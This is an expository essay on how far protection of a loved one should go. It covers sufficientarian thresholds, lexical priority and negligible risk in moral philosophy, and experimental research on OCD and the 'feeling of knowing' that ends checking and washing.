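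Robeyns's two main arguments concern wealth. The first is that money held by the extremely rich could meet other people's urgent needs while sacrificing little of moral importance. The second is that the rich can turn their wealth into political power, which undermines democracy. The second argument also applies to a guardian who seeks authority over the street to close it. As Hickey notes, political power is positional, so some people having too much of it leaves others with too little.

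A ceiling seems to conflict with the negative thesis, since it is a distributive requirement above the threshold. Hickey replies that Robeyns proposed it for a world where many people lack enough, whereas the negative thesis applies only when everyone has enough. The two are then consistent, but a ceiling defended this way no longer applies once everyone has enough. On a street where every household is already safe enough, it would not stop one family from hiring the guard for all the spare hours. Hickey also suggests giving up the strong negative thesis, which avoids this result.

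### Objections to the line

Residual risk can fall smoothly, so it is hard to see why a claim should end at 1 in 16,000 rather than 1 in 17,000. Casal found it strange that a person should go from absolute priority to none once they reach a threshold. Timmer answers that any ranking of benefits produces such jumps. John Rawls, for example, put basic liberties ahead of equal opportunity, so a person whose liberties are secure also loses priority abruptly.

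The remaining objection is that any particular line is arbitrary. Timmer compares this to arguing that day and night are the same because no exact moment separates them. He adds that a fair democratic procedure can set the figure, provided people can challenge it later. This defends a public standard better than a private one, because the neighbours have no vote on what the guardian regards as safe enough. Timmer also suggests treating people as below the threshold when their position is unclear. Applied to safety, that rule favours more protection, and if the line is very vague, outsiders could bear the burden of a good deal of it.

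Critics also object that sufficientarians are indifferent to unfairness above the threshold. Casal imagines a hospital that has given every patient enough medicine, food and comfort, and then receives a donation that pays for delicious meals and the best of world cinema. If the administrators give all of it to a few favourite patients, they act unfairly, although everyone has enough. They would seem equally unfair if they spent the money on extra safety equipment for a few wards that were already safe.

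Some sufficientarians, such as David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen, accept the indifference and think it plausible once people are free from duress. Shields avoids the objection by allowing that reasons to benefit people continue above the line. His answer makes protection harder to cap, because the indifference was what ended the guardian's claim. If fairness still counts above the line, a guardian whose child is safe enough, but less safe than the neighbours' children, can ask for more.

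Crisp supports indifference by comparing the rich with the super-rich, but the comparison may not apply to protection. In his example, someone can offer fine wine to either group, and he finds it absurd that the rich must come first because they are worse off. Hickey responds that principles of justice apply where resources are moderately scarce, which they are not in a world where this is the choice to be made. Road space and public money are scarce, so extra safety for a safe child often takes something from someone.

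### Absolute priority below the line

Most sufficientarians give lexical priority to people below the threshold. Knight sets the threshold at 100 units of whatever good is at stake and compares two outcomes. In one, A has 200 units and B has 99. In the other, both have 100. Sufficientarians must choose the second, which takes 100 units from A so that B can gain one. They must also choose it if ten people, or several billion, are in A's position.

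If B is the child and the others are outsiders, the threshold does not protect the outsiders until the child reaches it. While the child is below it, the guardian can demand as much as if the child's safety had lexical priority at every level.

Crisp responds that only non-trivial benefits have absolute priority, and a gain of one unit may be too small to qualify. Knight replies that a non-trivial benefit may be only minutely larger than a trivial one. It is hard to believe that such a small increase could turn a benefit with almost no weight into one that outweighs any benefit to people above the threshold.

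Huseby, on the other hand, argues that if small benefits to many people can add up, enough minor disappointments could outweigh one person's excruciating and lasting pain. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering electric shocks, and stopping them would interrupt the World Cup final for a huge audience. Knight agrees that we ought to stop the shocks.

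But Knight thinks the example is misleading because it sets one identified victim against an anonymous crowd. In his alternative, an airport can either renovate its shabbiest terminal with no risk of serious injury or build a new one, which will probably seriously injure a handful of construction workers. The only benefits of the new building are shorter queues and nicer surroundings for ten million passengers a year. Knight thinks building it is permissible. He adds that sufficientarians can't reply that the workers chose a risky job, because the standard view gives the same priority to protecting people from insufficiency when they are responsible for it, even if they deliberately burn down their own houses.

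The example is persuasive partly because people do build airports and bridges on these terms. However, each worker's risk is small at the time of the decision, so a defender of absolute priority might answer that nobody is below the line at that point. Whether this answer works depends on how sufficientarians treat risk.

Knight's own solution is "weighted sufficientarianism", which gives extra but limited weight to bringing people up to the threshold. On this view, a large enough burden on outsiders can outweigh the child's claim even while the child is still below the threshold. Timmer likewise treats the objection as applying to absolute priority, not to thresholds as such. If Knight and Timmer are right, limiting the weight of the child's claim protects outsiders more than the threshold does.

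### Upward transfers

Frankfurt thought that when resources are too scarce for everybody to have enough, we should maximise the number of people who do. Critics object that this can mean taking from the worst off to help someone who nearly has enough. Timmer illustrates the problem with a threshold of 10. The table leaves out two people who are above the threshold either way.

| Distribution | Kourtney | Kim | Number below 10 | Total shortfall |
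|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

A rule that only counts how many people have enough favours B, because B gets Kim over the threshold. Kim gains one unit, but Kourtney loses eight. If the good is safety, the council has taken nearly all the protection from one child to help another who was almost safe already.

Most sufficientarians avoid this by taking the size of each shortfall into account, which makes A better. Timmer notes that counting only how many people fall below the threshold still makes sense in some emergencies, for example when nobody below it will survive.

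Whether a rule counts the people below the threshold or the size of their shortfalls matters for a child who can never be safe enough, perhaps because of an incurable illness. If only the number of people counts, no measure for this child counts as an improvement, because none will bring the child up to the threshold. If shortfalls count, every measure that makes the child safer is an improvement, and if shortfalls also have lexical priority, every such measure justifies any burden on people above the threshold. With that priority, the more humane rule has no stopping point for people who cannot reach the threshold.

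### Enough under risk

The discussion so far has assumed that each person has a definite amount of the good, but a guardian has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. In *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) observed that earlier work had not examined sufficientarianism under risk, and developed a version for such cases.

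In a choice under risk, there are several possible states of the world, each with a known probability, and each option gives every person some level of welfare in every state. There are two ways to check whether people have enough. An ex ante view averages each person's welfare over the states and then compares that average with the threshold. An ex post view compares each person's welfare with the threshold in every state separately, and then takes the probabilities into account.

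Adler and colleagues defend the ex post approach. Written as a quantity to minimise, their criterion is

S = Σₛ πₛ × Σᵢ [g(θ) − g(uᵢₛ)]

Here πₛ is the probability of state s, θ is the threshold and uᵢₛ is person i's welfare in that state. The inner sum includes only people below the threshold. The function g rises with welfare, and its shape determines whether deep shortfalls get extra weight. The option with the smaller S is better, however small the difference. Welfare above the threshold matters only if two options have the same S.

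Suppose the threshold is 100 and g leaves welfare as it is. A child's welfare will be 120 if all goes well, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would reduce it to 20. As before, each protective measure halves the risk.

| Measures | Chance of accident | Expected welfare | Shortfall, ex ante | Expected shortfall, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 119.99 | 0 | 0.008 |
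| 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 119.995 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 1 in 40,000 | 119.9975 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,240,000 | 119.99999 | 0 | 0.000008 |

On the ex ante view, the child has enough from the start, because an expected welfare of 119.99 is well above 100. On the ex post view, an accident would leave the child 80 units short, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that is an expected shortfall of 0.008. Further measures shrink this shortfall but never eliminate it, so an outcome threshold applied ex post always leaves the guardian with something to reduce. Counting the people who have enough, instead of the size of the shortfall, would not help, since each measure also raises their expected number.

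The priority rule allows large losses to outsiders. Suppose the first measure would permanently lower the welfare of a million neighbours from 130 to 110. They would all still have enough, so their losses can't outweigh a reduction of 0.004 in the child's expected shortfall, and the ex post view favours the measure. An ex ante sufficientarian who uses welfare above the line to break ties would reject it, because the child gains 0.005 units of expected welfare while each neighbour loses 20.

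The ex post view does limit what outsiders must bear if they might fall below the line. If closing the street delays ambulances and gives one neighbour an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up at 20, it adds 0.008 to the expected shortfall and removes only 0.004, so the street should stay open. The view counts everyone's shortfalls equally, which a guardian who cares only about one child would not do. But losses that leave people above the line can't outweigh a reduction in the total shortfall.

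Adler and colleagues also consider what they call "upper-limit" sufficientarianism, which ignores welfare above the threshold altogether. It is the formal counterpart of a strict negative thesis. If everyone were certain to have enough, no further protection would count as an improvement. But as long as any risk of falling short remains, a measure that reduces the total shortfall counts as better, however much welfare it takes from people who stay above the threshold.

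The protected person can lose as well. In one proof, Adler and colleagues compare a safe option that puts everyone exactly at the threshold with a gamble whose outcome everyone shares. With the numbers above, the gamble gives everyone 120, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that they all fall to 20 instead. Each person's expected welfare is almost 20 units higher with the gamble, but the safe option is better on the ex post view. In a family, keeping the child indoors at a welfare of 100 would be better on that view than letting the child out.

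Adler and colleagues accept this conflict as a drawback of absolute priority. They contrast their view with prioritarianism, in which a very small chance of severe hardship is not a major concern. Knight's weighted version would treat such a chance similarly. Taking 20 units from even one neighbour would be justified only if a unit of shortfall below the line counted about 5,000 times as much as a unit above it. With any smaller weight, the guardian has to stop, but the finite weight produces that stopping point, as it did without any threshold in the guardian example.

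Knight's airport example has the same structure. Before construction begins, every worker may have enough in expectation, so an ex ante sufficientarian can approve the new terminal, but an ex post sufficientarian who gives shortfalls absolute priority has to renovate the old one.

The ex ante view caps protection, but it can do so far too early. Suppose a second child is equally likely to have a welfare of 200, if all goes well, or 20, after an accident. Expected welfare is 110, so this child counts as having enough despite a one-in-two chance of disaster. The better the child's life would otherwise be, the more danger the ex ante view allows. A sufficientarian could add a probability threshold to protect this child while still disregarding the first child's 1 in 10,000 risk.

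## Moral philosophy: how small a risk may be ignored

If a child's life has lexical priority over other people's convenience, it is hard to see how a guardian could ignore any risk to it, even one of 1 in 10,000. Lexical priority is easy to apply when we know what each choice will cause. Faced with one death or any number of mild headaches, many philosophers would choose the headaches. But almost every real choice involves only a chance of death, and critics argue that lexical priority then leads to absurd results. Several of its defenders reply that some risks are small enough to ignore.

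### Huemer's three options

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argued that people who believe in lexical priority can respond to uncertainty in three ways, all of them bad. One of his examples was the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences.

Under zero tolerance, the priority applies no matter how small the probability is. No court could convict anyone, because guilt is never certain. A guardian would have to treat every outing and every day at home as a matter of life and death, because a child could die in either place.

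If the priority applies only when harm is certain, it almost never applies. A parent could then justify leaving a toddler alone beside a swimming pool for a large enough benefit, because the child might not fall in.

The remaining option is a probability threshold. Above it, no benefit can justify the risk, but below it, a large enough benefit can.

Some philosophers defend zero tolerance by narrowing what it forbids. They appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intentionally harming innocent people is always wrong, but causing the same harm as a side effect can be permissible. People usually know what they intend, so the narrower rule still permits most ordinary activities. Huemer objects that nobody can be completely certain of their own intentions, or of whether the person they mean to harm is innocent. A parent has little reason to doubt a child's innocence. But a parent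 whose only commitment is never to harm the child intentionally no longer has a protective goal, because that commitment gives no reason to prevent accidents, for example by fitting a stair gate.

### The problems of permissiveness and risk

Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses what Lee-Stronach called the problem of permissiveness and the problem of risk.

The problem of permissiveness is that if death has infinite weight, as the child's death did for the guardian, every risk of death is equally bad. In Smith's example, a doctor would be allowed to give a patient a drug with a 1 in 5 chance of being fatal instead of one that is almost safe.

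Ranking options first by their risk of death avoids this, as it did for the guardian. Lee-Stronach and Smith express the ranking by giving each outcome a pair of numbers, such as (−1, 0) for a death and (0, −1) for a headache.

The pairs don't solve the problem of risk. Suppose a friend has a headache, and a short drive to the pharmacy has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. Driving scores (−0.0000001, 0), which ranks below the (0, −1) for leaving the headache untreated, so it would be wrong to go, even if the drive could cure a billion headaches.

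Lee-Stronach's remedy is a de minimis threshold, which lets the decision-maker ignore any outcome less likely than a set probability and scale up the other probabilities so that they add up to one. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, the decision-maker ignores the fatal accident, so the drive scores (0, 0) and fetching the painkillers becomes permissible.

Smith would keep the ignored outcomes in the model in case new evidence makes them more likely. To apply his numbers to a family, suppose a child has a 99% chance of being well tomorrow, a 0.99% chance of a minor illness and a 0.01% chance of a serious one. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the parent may ignore the serious illness. But if the child wakes up ill, the probability of serious illness rises to 1 in 100 and the parent has to consider it, which would be impossible if the parent had deleted it from the model.

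Smith claims that people may ignore risks below the threshold, but he leaves open whether they may also take them into account. If they may, a guardian who burdens the neighbours to remove a risk of 1 in 100 million does nothing wrong. A de minimis rule of this kind permits guardians to ignore small risks, but to protect outsiders it would have to require them to.

### Small risks that add up

Huemer's main objection to thresholds is that risks can each fall below one and still exceed it together. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 per act, and a guardian is considering 100 independent outings, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing the child. Every outing passes. The chance that at least one is fatal is

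1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 1 in 200, which is 50 times the threshold. The guardian may therefore allow each outing but not all of them.

Huemer calls this a failure of agglomeration. It violates what he named the "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong" principle, that if doing A is fine whether or not you do B, and doing B is fine whether or not you do A, then doing both is fine. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith had used a similar argument against absolute moral rules in 2006. Their example was whether to kill a skier who endangers several other people when nobody is sure the skier is doing so on purpose.

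Reasons in favour of acting have the same problem. Huemer imagines a donor who believes that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of modest help for the poor. With the donor's support, two artists would each have slightly less than the threshold probability of producing one. The threshold then implies that the donor should support both artists but not either one alone. Similarly, a stair gate and a smoke alarm might each reduce a child's risk by too little to count, but together reduce it enough to justify any burden on the neighbours.

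Risks also add up over time. A yearly risk of 1 in a million comes to about 1 in 12,500 over an 80-year life, and to about 1% over 10,000 years. People who guard a city or a store of radioactive waste may have to consider the longer period.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, describes a society that can take a small risk each week that a child will live in torture, in exchange for everyone else's happiness. Each week's risk is below the threshold, but the total eventually exceeds it. He proves that this problem affects any rule that judges an act only by its own risk. If such a rule permits some risks and forbids others, it can give different verdicts on the same conduct, depending on whether we describe it as many acts or as one.

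### Choosing the unit

A threshold therefore needs a unit as well as a number. Suppose the guardian's child again faces a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, now spread evenly over 100 outings, and each protective measure costs £100 a year and halves the risk. The table shows what a threshold of 1 in 10,000 requires.

| Unit | Starting risk per unit | Highest yearly risk allowed | Measures needed | Yearly cost |
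|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outing | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100 | 0 | £0 |
| One year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | £400 |
| An 18-year childhood | about 1 in 56 | 1 in 180,000 | 8 | £800 |
| An 80-year life | about 1 in 13 | 1 in 800,000 | 10 | £1,000 |

Two parents can both truthfully claim to accept risks below 1 in 10,000 and still disagree about what to do. The one who wants to take the child out can calculate the risk per outing, while the one who wants another lock can calculate it over a lifetime.

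A guardian can also measure risk over different periods for different people. Suppose closing the street sends lorries past a neighbour's house on 100 days a year, with a 1 in 20,000 chance each day of killing the neighbour. The daily risk is below the threshold, though it adds up to about 1 in 200 a year. Suppose also that the child faces a risk of 1 in 500,000 a year, which adds up to about 1 in 6,250 over 80 years and is then above the threshold. The guardian can therefore treat the child's risk as a compelling reason to close the street while ignoring a yearly risk to the neighbour that is 2,500 times as large. To prevent this, someone other than the guardian would have to choose the period and apply it to everyone.

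### Replies to the adding-up problem

One way to keep small risks from adding up is to apply the threshold to whole sequences of acts, so that each risk counts toward a fixed limit. If the limit for a lifetime is 1 in 10,000, the child can go on two outings that each carry a risk of 1 in 20,000, and the guardian must refuse a third, however much the child would enjoy it. Huemer makes the same point about courts. Even if they convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, millions of trials would exceed the limit, and a large society could hardly have a criminal justice system.

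It is also unclear whose acts count against the budget. If everyone's do, yesterday's convictions make it harder to justify one today. If each person has a separate budget, one jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need to be 99% sure. Separate budgets would also mean that two parents could double the number of outings by taking turns to drive.

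Another approach applies the threshold to each potential victim separately. Courts can then operate, because any particular person's chance of being wrongly punished is small. Huemer grants that this helps somewhat, since several acts seldom endanger the same person. But when people protect close family, the risks usually do fall on the same person, as when every outing endangers the same child.

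A limit on the risk to each person can also be disastrous for outsiders. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war in different ways and must not impose a risk above 10% on any innocent person. Shooting the enemy leader's brother breaks this rule, because there is a 10.1% chance that he is a non-combatant. The soldier obeys the rule if he fires a nuclear missile at one of ten cities picked at random, since each resident has only a 10% chance of being in the target city. He may therefore kill a million people for certain but may not take a 10.1% risk of killing one. Under such a rule, a guardian could make a grave danger to outsiders permissible by choosing at random which neighbourhood faces it.

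### Dividing up the outcomes

A threshold causes problems even for a single act, because people can describe the act's outcomes more or less finely. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills, of which ten are poison and the rest are painkillers. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, we can't ignore the 1 in a million chance of handing a friend poison. But if each poison pill counts as a separate outcome, its chance is 1 in 10 million, and we can ignore all ten. If each painkiller counts separately too, every outcome falls below the threshold, leaving nothing to base a decision on.

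If a child faces 1,000 separate dangers, each with a 1 in a million chance of killing the child in a given year, a parent who dismisses them one by one ignores a total yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000.

Lee-Stronach's answer is to ignore an outcome only when it is much less likely than the act's most likely outcome. This rule always leaves at least one outcome to consider, but Smith shows that describing the outcomes in more detail can still change which of the others we ignore.

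Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that setting the threshold differently won't remove the difficulty. He compares two commanders who each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, when risks below 0.3% may be ignored. If the first commander's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 civilians inside. That risk is above the threshold, so the test is wrong. The second commander's missile would hit either a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.2%, which is below the threshold, so the test is permissible, although the danger is practically the same.

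Barrington also objects that people who ignore a risk stop considering how likely or how severe it is. Suppose a clinician may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. One dose of a vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Another has a 1 in a million chance, because the clinician has mixed in a chemical to watch the liquid turn pink. The clinician may ignore both risks, so has no reason to prefer the safer dose. Similarly, if the chance of hitting someone on the drive to work is small enough to ignore, it is still small enough to ignore when the car is rigged to set off the world's nuclear weapons on impact.

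If parents ignored a small risk, they would have no reason to take easy precautions against it. Suppose a drive has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing the child, and a seat belt halves it. If the parent values avoiding the child's death at £2 million, as in the guardian example, the belt is worth 10p a trip, which is enough to justify the second it takes to fasten, but it would be worth nothing if the parent ignored the risk.

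### Ignoring the abnormal

Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal, not merely improbable. An outcome is abnormal if, given the evidence, it would require special explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car has a fatal crash on a short trip, something must have gone wrong, such as a brake failure. If someone draws a poison pill at random from a pile, the outcome needs no special explanation, because that pill was as likely to be drawn as any other. Smith calls risk measured this way "normic".

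He gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal. People may ignore outcomes above a chosen degree, and they use ordinary probabilities for the rest. The degree of "A or B" is the lower of the degrees of A and B:

ab(A or B) = min(ab(A), ab(B))

This prevents people from dividing a serious risk into parts they can ignore. Suppose someone spends an hour in a quarantine ward without protection and has an 80% chance of catching the disease. The chance of catching it in any one second is tiny. But infection in the first second needs no more explanation than infection at some point in the hour, so the visitor can't dismiss the danger second by second. Describing the possibilities in finer detail can change some verdicts, but Smith proves that the verdicts eventually stop changing.

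The same formula removes the problem of risks that add up. Suppose a fatal crash is abnormal enough to ignore on each of a thousand similar drives. A fatal crash on at least one of them is as abnormal as the least abnormal of those crashes, and since they are all equally abnormal, it can be ignored too. A parent may therefore allow all the drives as well as each one, whether the risk is assessed by the day or over a lifetime.

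This would give parents a stable reason to ignore some dangers, but it can also allow them to ignore very probable ones. A parent who may ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance of a crash on each drive may also ignore the chance of at least one crash in 100,000 such drives, which is above 99%. Smith acknowledges that his theory can allow this and finds it troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high. For many parents the stakes are extremely high, so their thresholds might be very strict.

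Other risks cannot be ignored, however small. If one pill in a billion is poison and someone picks at random, the fatal outcome has degree 0, so no threshold excludes it. Since life has lexical priority, curing a headache can't justify giving someone one of these pills. By the same reasoning, parents who knew that one jar of baby food in a billion was contaminated could not use a random jar merely for convenience. They would also have reason to make the manufacturer bear any lesser cost of finding the contaminated jar.

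### Lundgren and Stefánsson's objections

The philosophers Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson raised three objections to ignoring abnormal outcomes. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers them. The objections concern a theory with no lexical ranking, but they also apply to the lexical version.

They objected that people might choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Suppose two cots are equally good in all normal circumstances, but one collapses in an abnormal one. Parents who ignore that possibility have no reason to prefer the sturdier cot. Smith thinks we could accept this result, but he also offers a repair. People who find two options tied after setting aside abnormal outcomes should choose the one with the higher ordinary expected value. This repair requires only precautions that cost nothing. The parents should buy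 the sturdier cot if the prices are equal, but if it costs a penny more, there is no tie and they may buy the other.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also objected to ignoring risks that people could easily manage, such as Lyme disease, which may have no identifiable symptoms in its early stages. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. People with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the disease when they book a holiday. If they find a bite, having the disease would need less explanation, and they may have to take it into account. This is reasonable for holidays, but it doesn't help with the seat belt, since drivers get no warning before most trips and buckling up takes a second.

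Their last objection is that some abnormal risks are too severe to ignore, such as high levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials. Smith answers that a low average level doesn't make a high level abnormal. People could ignore the danger only if they had better evidence, such as thorough tests that had found the materials safe.

He thinks people may sometimes ignore even the most extreme outcomes. In an example he takes from Dylan Balfour, a shopper chooses between two supermarkets. The route to one passes some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance of colliding with an envoy's car and indirectly causing a nuclear war. If the shopper had to consider this risk, it could outweigh the distance and the prices. A parent who gives a child's life lexical priority has the same problem on every errand, with the child's death in place of the war.

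### Limiting what small losses can add up to

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach defend absolute priorities using orthodox expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Smith explains how this can work. Suppose one headache has a disvalue of 1, a second adds ½, a third adds ¼, and so on. The total never reaches 2, so if a death has a disvalue of 2, no number of headaches can outweigh it. But because 2 is finite, a small chance of death can matter less than a single headache.

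To apply this to the guardian, suppose the child's death counts as 1,000, the first neighbour's loss counts as 1, and each additional neighbour's loss counts 0.1% less than the one before. The neighbours' total then approaches 1,000 without reaching it.

| Reduction in the child's risk | Value | Neighbours whose losses outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| From certain death to no risk | 1,000 | no number is enough |
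| 1 in 2 | 500 | 693 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 106 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 |

On one view, a guardian can limit a child's protection without setting a probability threshold. The child's life outranks any number of small losses when death is certain, but for the small risks of ordinary life, the guardian weighs the danger against the losses that precautions would cause and eventually stops adding them.

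The drawback, as Smith points out, is that some people's wellbeing counts for less than others'. In the example, the 693rd neighbour's loss counts half as much as the first neighbour's, only because other people have already suffered losses. This matters most for large groups of outsiders. Once the guardian has burdened 10,000 neighbours, similar losses to everyone else on Earth would add less than 0.05 to the total. The guardian could then burden all of them to reduce the child's risk by 1 in 20,000, although such a small reduction would not have justified burdening one person at the start.

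Lee-Stronach defends the unequal treatment by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on whether we do wrong to achieve it. If a society tortures a child to make everyone else happy, that happiness counts for less. This is plausible for rules about our own conduct, such as a ban on torture, but less so for protection. Neighbours who drive normally down their street have not wronged the child, so it is unclear why their losses should count for less.

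### The precautionary principle

Governments have a similar problem when they guard against disasters. Under the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Bartha and DesRoches, and later Steel and Bartha, interpret the principle lexically, ranking options first by the probability of catastrophe and second by ordinary costs and benefits. They defend this partly by arguing that in some high-stakes decisions, the probabilities and values are too uncertain for an ordinary calculation, and a simple rule may work better.

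In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson grants that the rule may be useful but finds it extreme. He imagines a government that is willing to avoid a lockdown because the economic gain is worth the risk to patients. Then an expert whom nobody trusts much warns that intensive care may have to treat one more patient than the other experts predicted, just enough to count as a catastrophe. Under the rule, no economic gain can then justify avoiding a lockdown.

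A child's death isn't a matter of degree in this way. Stefánsson notes that one death is a catastrophe for a family, though not for society. But a probability threshold has the same defect, and Stefánsson extends the criticism to Lee-Stronach's and Smith's theories. If the cut-off is 1 in a million, a risk just above it can justify closing every street in the city, but a risk just below it can't justify closing one street for a minute.

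Making the threshold vague doesn't help. Suppose someone offers the guardian £1,000 a year for each additional 1 in 10 million of yearly risk to the child. No single step turns a negligible risk into a serious one, so the guardian accepts each offer. After 1,000 steps, the added risk is 1 in 10,000, and the guardian would rather return to the start than keep the £1 million a year. The guardian's preferences are now circular. If the guardian instead regards both accepting and refusing as wrong at some borderline step, that step has no permissible option. Stefánsson argues that every version of the lexical rule leads to circular preferences, a choice with no permissible option, or a sudden jump in how risks are treated.

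### Finite weight

Huemer recommends giving up lexical priority and instead giving the harm a finite weight and multiplying it by its probability, as the guardian did in stopping after four measures. The guardian can then count risks by the outing or by the lifetime and reach the same total, apart from a small correction for overlap. The drawback is that enough small benefits can outweigh the child's life. With the harm weighted at £2 million, the guardian would accept all 1,000 offers, since the added risk counts as a loss of only £200 a year. Many parents would find that repellent, even if they take comparable risks with their children for much less.

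Barrington proposes a compromise called Filtered Maximization. People first rule out any act that creates too great a risk of violating a duty, then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. If the guardian's limit is a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the guardian must take at least four measures. After that, the child's risk has a finite value and the guardian weighs it against the costs, stopping at four measures if they cost £100 and at seven if they cost £10. Unlike people who ignore small risks, this guardian still has a reason to fasten the seat belt. But the guardian must still choose a unit, and outsiders' losses don't count until the child's risk is within the limit, so the guardian would have to close every road in the city if that were the only way to reach 1 in 10,000.

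## Experiments and surveys: when people stop protecting

Parents check the front door before bed, perhaps twice, and then stop, although a burglar could still break a window. They seldom work out what probability of a break-in they would accept. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can't stop at that point, and much of the evidence on how other people stop comes from psychologists trying to explain this difficulty.

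### A feeling that ends the task

In *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder as a Disturbance of Security Motivation* (2004), Szechtman and Woody introduced the idea that an inner "feeling of knowing" ends a round of checking, and that the disorder results when this feeling fails. They called the feeling yedasentience, from the Hebrew for knowing and the Latin for feeling.

Woody and Szechtman later described the motivational system behind it as a loop. The brain looks for signs of a possible threat. A sign sets off wariness that continues even if the sign disappears. Wariness brings anxiety, which makes the threat seem more real and keeps the loop running. Wariness also prompts precautions, and the feeling of knowing then shuts the loop down. The system tolerates many false alarms, since failing to prepare for a real danger could be fatal.

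The threat can be to someone else. Another article with the same main title, *Obsessive-compulsive disorder as a disturbance of security motivation*, examines why the disorder often occurs with other disorders and includes danger to "intimate others" among the triggers. The theory therefore applies to a parent guarding a child as well as to a person worried about germs.

Woody and Szechtman explained in *Motivation, Time Course, and Heterogeneity in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* that the system that produces wariness eventually runs down on its own, though precautions normally shut it down sooner. For example, a parent who lies awake and never checks the door will still calm down eventually.

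### Washing off a harmless threat

Hinds, Woody and colleagues (2010), in *The psychology of potential threat*, tested the theory on 76 students and other volunteers with no known psychiatric diagnosis. Some put a hand and arm into a hospital bin labelled "Pediatrics" and moved them around for two minutes. The researchers had used yellow food colouring, chocolate and other ingredients to make the clean nappies inside look soiled. The rest put their hand into a bin of clean packing foam.

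Half of each group then washed their hands in running water for 30 seconds. The others made the same movements without water. Finally, everyone washed for as long as they liked.

The researchers measured wariness by how much heart rate rises and falls with breathing. This variation shrinks when the body prepares for a possible threat, and it shrank more in the people who had touched the nappies. Among them, those who washed with water returned to their starting level, but those who only made the washing movements stayed wary until they could wash properly.

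In another of the experiments, volunteers who weren't allowed to wash stayed wary for the 22 minutes that the researchers followed them. In a third, the researchers tried to calm people by getting them to reconsider the threat. This didn't return their wariness to its starting level, although washing did.

The nappies were clean, so washing did not lower the danger of infection. Information about the danger had not been enough to stop people being wary, and neither was making the washing motions with dry hands. Washing with water was enough, but it also gives people a good reason to believe their hands are clean, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the action from the effect of believing that it worked.

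### Blocking the feeling with hypnosis

A more direct test is to take the feeling away and see whether people carry on. Woody, Lewis and colleagues (2005) did this with hypnosis in *Induction of compulsive-like washing by blocking the feeling of knowing*. They recruited 149 people, 91 who were easy to hypnotise and 58 who were not.

In pilot studies, the researchers dipped people's hands in wet dirt and warned them of dangerous bacteria, but the volunteers didn't believe the warning, perhaps because they were in a university hospital. In the main study, the researchers hypnotised everyone and asked half to imagine touching something disgusting and contaminated, such as vomit. The other half imagined something relaxing. The hypnotist then told half of each group that washing their hands would bring little or no satisfaction, and told the others that it would feel as satisfying as usual. A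 camera above the sink recorded how long they washed.

The suggestion lengthened washing by about 20 seconds, but only among easily hypnotised people who had imagined contamination. Across all conditions, people who imagined contamination washed for 31 seconds on average, and people who imagined relaxing washed for 21. The hard-to-hypnotise volunteers heard the same words but did not wash significantly longer, which suggests that the others weren't just doing what they thought was expected of them.

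These figures leave out three people who washed for about four to five minutes. The next longest wash lasted 72 seconds. All three had imagined contamination and been told they would feel no satisfaction, which fits the theory, and two stopped only when the experimenter intervened. However, one of the three was hard to hypnotise. The hard-to-hypnotise group had only 14 or 15 people in each condition, so including this person would have raised the group's average in that condition by roughly 15 seconds.

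The hypnotist's suggestion concerned satisfaction, which may not be the same as a feeling of knowing that one is safe. Even so, it changed both how washing felt and how long people washed, which is hard to explain if people stop when they judge that their hands are clean enough.

### Patients who cannot stop

A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder might react too strongly to a hint of danger, or might react normally and then fail to calm down. In *When Too Much Is Not Enough*, Hinds, Woody and colleagues (2012) called the first a starting problem and the second a stopping problem, and used the nappies to test which explanation was right.

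One experiment compared 57 patients who washed compulsively with 57 people of similar age and sex who reported no mental disorder. Each participant touched wet nappies, dry nappies or foam, washed for up to 30 seconds, and then washed again for as long as they wanted.

Just after touching the nappies, patients and controls did not differ significantly in their heart measurements or in how contaminated they felt. The 30-second wash then calmed the controls much more than the patients, which supports the idea that the patients have trouble stopping. The groups also differed in how their wariness changed over time, and this effect was large by the usual conventions (partial eta-squared = 0.31).

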